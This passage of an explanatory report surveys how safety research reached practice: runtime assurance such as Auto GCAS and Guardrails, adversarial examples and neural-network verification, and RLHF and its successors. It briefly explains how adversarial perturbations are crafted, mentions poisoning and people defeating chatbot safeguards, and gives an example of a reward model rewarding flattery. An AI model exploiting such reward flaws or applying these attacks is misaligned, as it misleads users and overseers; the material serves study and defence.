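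That culture included pilots' distrust of a machine that could take the controls. The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off.

In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles to find out what counted as interference. Each pilot started a recovery when the ground felt uncomfortably close, then rated the timing and their own anxiety. From the results, the developers derived a limit of 1.5 seconds. If an automatic pull-up starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, an alert pilot would already have acted, so it is not a nuisance. The drone in the example descends 30 metres in 1.5 seconds,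 and a pull-up that starts anywhere below 80 metres would not be a nuisance.

Other features helped. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying. Auto GCAS stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. It always makes the manoeuvre that pilots learn in training, so they can recognise what the aircraft is doing.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest Air Force count as 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. An earlier count by the laboratory, whose most recent save was in July 2020, was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. Lockheed Martin gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of its Israeli branch repeated those figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, as NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения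 столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December.

Counting a "save" means judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easy when a student is unconscious and harder when a pilot is distracted. Even so, the system has at least kept pace with expectations for lives saved. Before the system was fielded, Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reported a forecast that it would save 10 people and 14 aircraft over the remaining life of the F-16.

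The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. The US Navy and Marine Corps, Canada and Australia are preparing to install it in their F/A-18s. AIAA's *Navy and Marines Corps Set to Install Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that these operators admit the system could have prevented several fatal crashes.

### Who deserves the credit

Auto GCAS has a monitor, a switch and a backup, and Hobbs and colleagues classify it as a Simplex design, but it did not originate with Sha's 2001 article. Although it entered service in 2014, pilots were already diving at the ground to set its timing in 1995, three years before the first Simplex paper and six before Sha's. In its account of the system, Lockheed Martin credits research by the company, the Air Force laboratory and NASA, and does not mention Simplex.

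The papers could still have influenced details of the version developed from 2007, but there is no documented sign that they did. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers in many fields have "independently reinvented" runtime assurance, which is plausible because keeping a backup is a natural idea. On this evidence, Auto GCAS did not come from academic work on Simplex, which described it afterwards.

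There is better evidence of influence in the other direction, from engineers who had built a working system to the standard. Auto GCAS is an example in an appendix to the second edition of F3269. Skoog later co-wrote a 2020 paper on applying F3269 to highly autonomous aircraft, and Nagarajan and colleagues say that the paper's ideas influenced the new requirements for systems with several monitors. The F-16 remains a success for applied research, but the researchers worked for the organisations that built and bought the system, and a citation count for Sha's article would not measure that success.

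### Where there is nothing safe to fall back on

Runtime assurance depends on the backup being able to reach a safe state. A car or a helicopter can often stop somewhere safe, an aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. The German cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, which is a reasonable backup over empty land. Over a city, bringing the aircraft down at once could kill someone, so under F3269 the operator would need a different backup or could not fly there.

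Two limits can also conflict, as when the only quick way for a drone to avoid a hillside leads into a prohibited area. One NASA design deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it may enter the prohibited area. A single system that considers all the limits together can find a better manoeuvre, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it would greatly increase cost and development time.

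The monitor also cannot react to a danger it cannot detect. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's path with a stored map, so it could miss a mast built after the map was made. Wrong navigation data could even make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. To prevent that, Auto GCAS disables automatic recovery when a system it depends on fails, which leaves the pilot unprotected. Perception Simplex, a design cited in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), extends the architecture to faulty sensing in cars, but it still needs a reliable way to detect the obstacle.

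Hobbs and colleagues advise using a simple controller alone if it can do the job, because runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for cyberattacks.

### Machine-learned controllers

One of the F3269 examples illustrates how a manufacturer could use the standard for an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with an automatic backup and then the human pilot behind it. Another describes an experimental aircraft, flown over two decades, whose neural network learns how the real aircraft differs from the designers' model. Its backup is a human safety pilot, so the example does not show whether a simple automatic backup would be enough.

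The most advanced recent flights used VISTA, a modified F-16. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, object that a sudden switch to a backup takes authority away from the pilot and can ruin a demanding manoeuvre. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the backup's commands with the pilot's. The backup's share is 0 in ordinary flight, rises as the aircraft approaches a limit, and reaches 1 only when the backup must take over completely.

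Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School in fourteen scenarios over five flights. It enforced limits on g-forces, minimum and maximum altitude, and the area in which the aircraft could fly, and it held every limit even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. They intend the system for AI pilots too, but a human was flying in all fourteen scenarios. A pilot trying to break the limits is a good substitute for a faulty neural network, although software can change its commands much faster than a pilot can move a stick.

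## Adversarial robustness and formal verification of neural networks

A runtime monitor protects an aircraft from a neural network's errors but does not change the network. Two related lines of research address the network itself. In adversarial robustness, researchers look for tiny input changes that make a network fail, and train networks to withstand them. In formal verification, they try to prove mathematically that no such changes exist. Few subjects in AI safety have attracted more academic work, but there is little public evidence of it in released products.

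### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took photographs that the image classifier AlexNet recognised correctly and searched for the smallest pixel change that would produce a chosen wrong answer. The altered photographs looked the same to a person, but AlexNet classified a set of them as ostriches, whatever they showed. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples and found one for every sample they tried on every network they studied. Some of the examples also fooled networks with a different design or entirely separate training data.

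Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. In one experiment, a network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly after so much noise was added that people could hardly read them. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation of why small changes to an input can mislead a network. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of *n* inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have an average magnitude of *m*. An attacker who raises each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative increases the total by ε*mn*. For a photograph with 150,000 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the total rises by 10.5, although each input moves by less than 1% of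 its range. Random noise raises the total in some places and lowers it in others, so most of its effect cancels out.

Each of these papers has many thousands of citations. Most of the people who wrote them worked at Google, so people at a large AI developer were doing this research from the beginning.

### Adversarial training and its price

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a remedy called adversarial training, in which the developer keeps generating adversarial examples against the current version of the network and trains it on them together with the ordinary data. On handwritten digits, this cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training with random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so the extra robustness did not reduce accuracy on this easy task. But when the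 improved network did misclassify an adversarial example, its average confidence was still 81%.

Robustness involves a large trade-off on harder images. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give figures for classifiers that Kaulen produced with certified training. This method grew out of adversarial training and also uses calculated bounds on the worst case, which makes the finished network easier to verify. The table shows three networks of the same basic design. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories.

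| Images | Largest change allowed in any pixel value | Correct on ordinary images | Correct and provably robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

Ordinary classifiers routinely exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Extending protection from changes of two brightness levels to changes of eight, which a person would still hardly notice, lowers accuracy by another 26 percentage points. The engineers in the AMLAS example needed their detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames. The tasks differ, but no carmaker would accept a loss of accuracy on ordinary images close to this large to protect against an attack that may never happen.

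### How a verifier proves robustness

A network is locally robust at an input, within a distance δ, if it gives the same answer for every input whose numbers each differ from the original's by at most δ. There are infinitely many such inputs, so a developer cannot establish local robustness by testing examples.

A very small network shows how a proof works. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and reports an obstacle whenever its output *y* is positive:

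*y* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) − 4.5 · max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

The ReLU function, max(0, *z*), leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most of the networks in this research consist of weighted sums and ReLUs. When both inputs are 1, *y* is 1 and the network reports an obstacle. The verifier has to show that *y* stays positive whenever each input is from 0.9 to 1.1, so δ is 0.1.

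The quickest method is to track the range of each quantity. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its ReLU is between 0 and 0.2. The lower bound on *y* is therefore 0.8 − 4.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. This bound is correct but too loose to rule out a negative output, because it combines two situations that cannot occur together. The sum is smallest when *x*₁ is 0.9, and the difference is largest when *x*₁ is 1.1.

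Splitting the problem into cases removes the contradiction. The first ReLU is always active because the sum never falls below 0.8, so only the second needs splitting.

- If *x*₁ is at most *x*₂, the second ReLU gives zero, and *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which is at least 0.8.
- If *x*₁ is greater than *x*₂, the formula becomes *y* = −3.5*x*₁ + 5.5*x*₂ − 1. This is smallest when *x*₁ is 1.1 and *x*₂ is 0.9, where *y* = 0.1.

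The true minimum is therefore 0.1, and the network reports the obstacle throughout the region. The next table repeats the calculation for other distances δ, where the interval bound is 1 − 11δ and the true minimum is 1 − 9δ.

| Distance δ | Interval bound on *y* | True minimum of *y* | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Intervals alone prove robustness |
| 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | Splitting proves robustness |
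| 0.12 | −0.32 | −0.08 | Not robust: the inputs 1.12 and 0.88 make *y* negative |

In the last row the verifier returns a counterexample, which the developer can check by running the network.

Each ReLU that could be on or off doubles the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. The best current tools delay splitting by using sloping bounds instead of fixed ranges. For a *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, *z*) is never above the straight line 0.5(*z* + 0.2). Substituting that line for the second ReLU gives *y* ≥ −1.25*x*₁ + 3.25*x*₂ − 1.45, whose minimum is also 0.1, so this proof needs no split. In larger networks, the errors in these bounds accumulate from layer to layer, and the tool still has to split some of the ReLUs.

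### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Their test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the memory available in certified aircraft electronics. As a possible replacement for the table, developers trained 45 small networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

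Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give bad advice at a point between the tested ones. Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLUs, so checking every combination of their two cases was infeasible. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear inequalities, to search for an input that would violate the requirement. It temporarily lets a ReLU's output be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Once it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

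Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements. They proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. The proofs took about eight hours of computing for one kind and three and a half for the other. Checking a requirement about distant, slower aircraft took 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

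Two of the failures are more instructive than the proofs. One network gave advice that disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. This was a real fault, but simulations had already revealed it. Another requirement failed on 35 networks because they tend to repeat their previous advice. The developers decided this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault was in the requirement.

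Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so small rounding errors could in principle invalidate its proofs. Proving that the networks give the intended advice also does not show that aircraft following it will avoid each other, a problem Katz and colleagues left for later work.

### The 2026 competition

The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test for verification tools. In a yearly competition held since 2020, the organisers run every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Thirteen tools took part in July 2026, and three solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the time limit of just under two minutes per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed about two seconds for many of them.

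The main track had 3,373 questions. The winner answered 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The average hides large differences between kinds of network:

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Winner's proofs | Winner's counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Predictor of the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 |
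| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, though a large language model can have more than a thousand times as many parameters. A carmaker may worry more about the three traffic-sign networks. The best of them recognises 96% of German road signs in ordinary tests, but no tool could prove robustness in any test case, even at the smallest distance in the benchmark.

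The 94% is hard to interpret as a measure of progress. A benchmark enters the main track if at least half the participants vote for it, which favours problems their tools can handle. But some proposers had removed the easy questions from their benchmarks first. A useful baseline is Kaulen's deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which answered 46% of the questions. It looks for a counterexample, tries one standard bounding method, and stops if neither works.

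Several networks were also simpler than the ones engineers use. The proposers made an object detector manageable by replacing the main part of YOLO with a much smaller network and reducing the images to 52 by 52 pixels.

An assessor would want to know how often the tools are wrong. The organisers marked as incorrect one answer from the winner and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Some of these answers were counterexamples that did not work. A false proof would be worse, because nobody can detect it by running the network once. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

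Verification tools have become much easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months. It answered 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner. A shortage of capable software therefore explains slow uptake less well than it did a few years ago.

### What practitioners worry about

No maker of cars or aircraft entered a tool. Nearly all the entrants work at universities, apart from a team led by a French public research institute. The list of entrants doesn't show who uses verifiers, so studies of practitioners are better evidence of demand.

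Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. All had relatively mature machine-learning programmes and none were startups, so they should have been better prepared than most. Yet most of their machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure the systems, according to the summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). That paper also describes a study by Boenisch and colleagues, whose 72 participants had little awareness of the threats because their employers put functionality first. Its own interviews with industry professionals were partly designed to test whether time, money and ethics affect the adoption of defences.

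How companies obtain their models is a further obstacle. Ten of Kumar's 28 organisations relied on machine learning as a service from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and only two built their systems from scratch. A company that rents a model usually cannot retrain it and does not have the weights that a verifier needs.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys practitioners and reviews the earlier interviews. The organisations in Kumar's study most feared poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Neither adversarial training nor a proof of local robustness is designed to prevent poisoning. Another study, based on fifteen interviews with practitioners, found evidence of real attacks on AI systems, but only rudimentary ones. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, is about the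 gap between research and practice. Its title refers to the calculation that researchers typically use to find adversarial examples.

These studies are about security, and few of their participants are likely to design vehicles. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2019) report two of their own surveys on formal methods in safety engineering in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*. Many practitioners considered formal methods promising and would use them if they could, but found them hard to learn, expensive, difficult to maintain and awkward to fit into existing processes. The surveys cover formal methods in general, but retraining a neural network every week makes at least the maintenance and process problems worse.

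Gleirscher and colleagues also recall the computer scientist Tony Hoare's question of how software became so reliable without proof. The usual answer is that better programming languages, inspection and testing prevented most dangerous mistakes. An engineer can reasonably hope that better data and testing will do the same for neural networks.

### Small changes and real failures

Engineers probably make little use of this research mainly because it addresses a problem they seldom have. A camera on a car fails because of low sun, fog, a dirty lens or an object that was missing from the training data. A proof for changes of up to eight brightness levels per pixel covers an enormous number of patterns that no weather could produce, but it does not cover fog, which changes most pixels by far more. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial examples as unlikely to occur naturally.

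An attacker could create such a pattern on purpose but has no reason to stay within the mathematical limit. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover or remove the sign.

Researchers chose to study small input changes partly because they are easy to define. An engineer can write the requirement for ACAS Xu in terms of distances, angles and speeds, but nobody can write a formula for which of all possible images contain a pedestrian. Local robustness avoids this problem because it requires only one correctly labelled image and the assumption that a tiny change will not alter what the image shows. However, the proof holds only for images very close to that one, and a car in use will encounter different images.

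Two of the 2026 benchmarks show how far the mathematics can be from practice. MetaRoom addresses a real problem, slight movements of a robot's camera, but the movements it uses are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The safeNLP benchmark uses sentence classifiers, including one that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The researchers turn each sentence and its paraphrases into points in a 30-dimensional space, draw a box around them and try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The winner found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence.

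Researchers have good replies to some of these criticisms. Grosse and colleagues accept that many of the settings are artificial, but point out that even these are hard to solve. If a network fails when its input has not visibly changed, it has not learned what its developers think it has, which is worth knowing even if no one ever attacks it.

Researchers have also moved towards more realistic questions. In one benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The researchers put an image generator in front of the controller, so the inputs become the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. The verifier can then cover a range of positions, not just a range of pixel values. Nine tools answered all 60 questions. The proof does not apply to scenes the generator cannot produce.

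Verification is best suited to networks whose inputs are a few physical measurements. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed the predictor of remaining component life to the competition to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry into closer contact. Some of the 62 questions about the predictor concern sensor readings that are off by up to 40%, and others concern whether the prediction moves in the right direction when a reading changes. A maintenance engineer would understand both kinds, and seven tools answered all 62.

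### Where the research has spread

The idea of measuring how much disturbance a network can tolerate has spread further than formal proofs have. For example, the AMLAS guidance, which companies have tried, includes a fog test that connects robustness testing to a hazard on the road.

Parts of the research have also entered standards and law. In 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 24029-2, a voluntary standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The European Union's AI Act lists adversarial examples among the attacks that makers of high-risk systems must address where appropriate, but it does not require adversarial training or a proof of robustness.

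Farrell and colleagues describe an autonomous underwater vehicle whose developers verified its neural networks. The vehicle follows pipes and cables to inspect them, and the networks identify objects in its sonar images. The developers combined verification with a safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, runtime monitoring and simulation. However, the vehicle was a low-cost platform in a programme funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency, so it is evidence of research use rather than routine engineering.

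The assumption of a determined attacker is much more realistic for language models than for cars. Many people search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and AI companies respond with measures such as classifiers that screen requests. But these attackers rewrite whole prompts, so a guarantee about tiny numerical changes would not stop them.

### Aviation's unfinished rules

Aviation has the strongest reason to want proofs because it has a very low tolerance for dangerous failures and normally traces each line of software to a requirement. This tracing doesn't work for a trained network, whose learned behavior isn't written as lines of code.

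EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has issued guidance for machine learning in a concept paper. The paper's second issue covers "Level 1" applications, which enhance what people can do, and "Level 2" applications, in which people and AI work together. EASA also managed a two-year research project to find concrete ways for applicants to show "learning assurance", its term for justified confidence in how developers built and trained a model. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis wrote the project's final report, which EASA announces in *Artificial Intelligence*.

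EASA and Collins Aerospace produced a joint report in 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, which is the most direct sign of EASA's interest in proofs. Ladner and colleagues cite it in connection with the Collins benchmark. The report shows that a regulator and a manufacturer took formal methods seriously enough to examine them, but it does not oblige any applicant to use them.

The industry standard, which is numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, is late. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, has worked on it since 2019. The committee opened a draft for public comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Its slides for a US Federal Aviation Administration meeting that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE,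 *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.

The consultation notice describes ED-324 as a process standard for development and certification approval. Such a standard could require evidence that a network is robust and let the applicant choose between proof and testing. Verification would then have to compete with large test campaigns on cost. EUROCAE does not plan to publish the supporting information and worked use cases until June 2027.

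*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project by American researchers, evaluates current methods of verification and validation. It describes great potential for machine learning in flight control and collision avoidance, but also the same uncertainty about how to use and certify it with confidence. Katz and colleagues chose collision avoidance as their application in 2017, and its networks are now among the easiest to verify. Manufacturers that want to rely on a verifier's proof still have no published industry standard for how much it would count.

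## Training from human feedback: a safety research method that became standard in AI companies

AI companies adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method from AI alignment research, in their products before there was a standard for it. People compare pairs of answers from an AI model, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind people preferred. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in its modern form in 2017, and OpenAI made it the basis of its default commercial language models in January 2022. By 2025 it was "a default ingredient" in the training of many large language models (Dung and Mai, 2025, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*).

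### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a program so that it earns more of a numerical reward. This works well when the designer can write the reward down, as with the score in a video game. But nobody has a formula for a clean table or a well-scrambled egg, and a robot trained on a rough approximation may score highly without doing the job.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) connected this difficulty with a wider concern that AI systems' objectives might not match human values. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot. The contractors chose the better clip, typically in three to five seconds. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the program learned to get high scores from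 it. Because the reward model could score new behaviour by itself, people had to judge less than 1% of what the program did. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The reward model gives each option a score *r*. The formula that turns two scores into a prediction is the one behind chess ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If someone asks a chatbot about a plan to sell heated umbrellas, it might warn that the battery would make the umbrella tiring to hold (answer A) or call the idea brilliant (answer B). If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, that the contractor chooses A. The model's error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, which is 0.31 if the contractor chooses A and 1.31 if the contractor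 chooses B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total error over thousands of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps every prediction at 95%, which limits how much one careless click can distort the scores.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. They trained the new version, InstructGPT, in three steps:

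1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, which makes this much faster than comparing pairs one at a time. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings.
3. The language model from the first step answered 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to get higher scores from the reward model.

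The third step penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. Training subtracts β · ln(*p*new/*p*start) from an answer's score, where *p*new/*p*start is how many times as likely the answer has become since the first step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reward model has a flaw and gives 2.0 to an umbrella answer that consists of compliments. If training has made that answer 20 times as likely and β is 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6. This lowers the answer's score to 1.4, below the 1.5 for the useful answer, whose probability has not changed. A large enough flaw would still outweigh the penalty.

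### What the InstructGPT study found

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The full-sized InstructGPT did better still. The table shows how often people chose its answers over those of other models of the same size.

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt written to make it follow instructions | 71% |
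| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, another such collection | 79% |
| GPT-3 after the first step only | 73% |

The last row is the most informative because it separates the effect of the reward model from the effect of imitating good answers. Few techniques in the earlier cases were compared so directly with a simpler baseline.

The people who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, so the result might have reflected only their tastes. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group that had produced none of the data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The advantage also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. But the judges were contractors rather than the customers who wrote those prompts, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Contractors agreed with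 one another on only about 73% of comparisons, and most comparisons had only one judge, to save money.

The safety results were more mixed. When a task required the model to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. It did no better on tests of social bias. Although people preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, it was slightly less truthful than the GPT-3 model of the same size on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

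### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption," and they measured the alignment tax (the drawbacks of using a safety technique) in two ways.

Training from human feedback required little extra computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, 1.6% of the 3,640 originally used to train GPT-3. The contractors' wages were an additional cost.

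The other was that, after the third step, the model did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues found that mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the third step recovered most of the loss. The model then beat GPT-3 on the sentence-completion test but remained behind on translation and two reading tests. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well, because it lowered the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

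For a company, these costs were small compared with the benefit. The computation per word is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a 1.3-billion-parameter model that customers like better is also more than a hundred times cheaper to run. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. The tax was negative in that sense, so even a company with no interest in safety had a reason to adopt the method.

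However, the study left out what is probably the largest part of the tax, the help users lose when a model refuses dangerous requests and, by mistake, some harmless ones. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. They wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed an instruction even when it could lead to harm. The low tax they reported is therefore for an obedient model, and the tax may be higher for a model that also declines dangerous requests.

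### Into the product

OpenAI announced on 27 January 2022 that InstructGPT models had become the default for developers using its language models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. The announcement is direct evidence that the research was in routine use and that a release decision depended on it. By 2026 the 2017 and 2022 papers had thousands of citations each.

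Customers had been trying earlier InstructGPT models for more than a year, but those had learned only from written demonstrations. The models that became the default used the same human feedback as the ones in the paper, but with what OpenAI called a slightly different training method.

The method went from the 2017 paper to the default product in less than five years. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers had published the same basic approach in 2012, for much simpler tasks. Counting from 2012, it took ten years, still less than the 11 years taken by the fastest technology in Redwine and Riddle's study. It spread without any regulator or standard requiring it.

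The researchers did not have to persuade another organisation to try their work. Christiano and Leike contributed to both papers, and OpenAI employed the team that put the method into its product. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who worked on the 2017 paper, later co-founded Anthropic, which developed the method's best-known successor.

### The successors

Having paid workers compare answers is slow and exposes them to a lot of unpleasant text. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in December 2022, uses an AI model for much of this work. First, the model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and is then trained on the revisions. In a second stage, an AI model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and these comparisons replace human ones in training the reward model. People still write the principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution.

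Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It works because, if the third training step runs to its optimum, the difference between two answers' rewards equals β times the difference between their values of ln(*p*new/*p*start). A developer can therefore put the language model's probabilities into the comparison formula and adjust them to fit people's choices directly. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the useful umbrella answer and halved that of the flattering one. With β at 0.2, the implied difference in reward is 0.2 × (0.69 + 0.69) = 0.28, which corresponds to a 57% chance that a person prefers the useful answer. If people choose it more often than that, training pushes the two probabilities further apart. With DPO, an engineering team has one fewer model to build and avoids reinforcement learning,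 which is notoriously unstable.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

| Method | Published | Early documented use |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 2017 | OpenAI's default models, January 2022 |
| Constitutional AI | 2022 | Anthropic's Claude, whose principles the company published in 2023 |
| DPO | 2023 | Meta's Llama 3, 2024 |
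| Deliberative alignment | 2024 | OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, 2024 |

The three later methods each went from publication to a major model faster than RLHF did, probably because companies already had the staff, data and software for this kind of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment were common at the leading companies by early 2026. Its experiments used DPO because Olmo 3, a recent family of open models, had used it. These are good signs of uptake, but they show little about how much each method contributes to a finished model, since companies combine several methods and seldom publish the proportions.

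### Written principles

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it described good behaviour in its instructions to contractors and in a chat room where researchers answered the contractors' questions. Companies have since started to publish more of this guidance. In 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, so developers cannot override OpenAI's safety limits and users cannot override developers' restrictions. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking for an ethical justification. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document is a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what current models do. The Model Spec deliberately leaves out training methods, so a company can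 adopt a written specification and still change how it trains its models freely.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong ones elsewhere. In March 2026 the company released tests that measure how well its models comply with each part of the document, so outsiders can now see the gap.

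On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision drops much of the detailed style advice and adds guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what people want.

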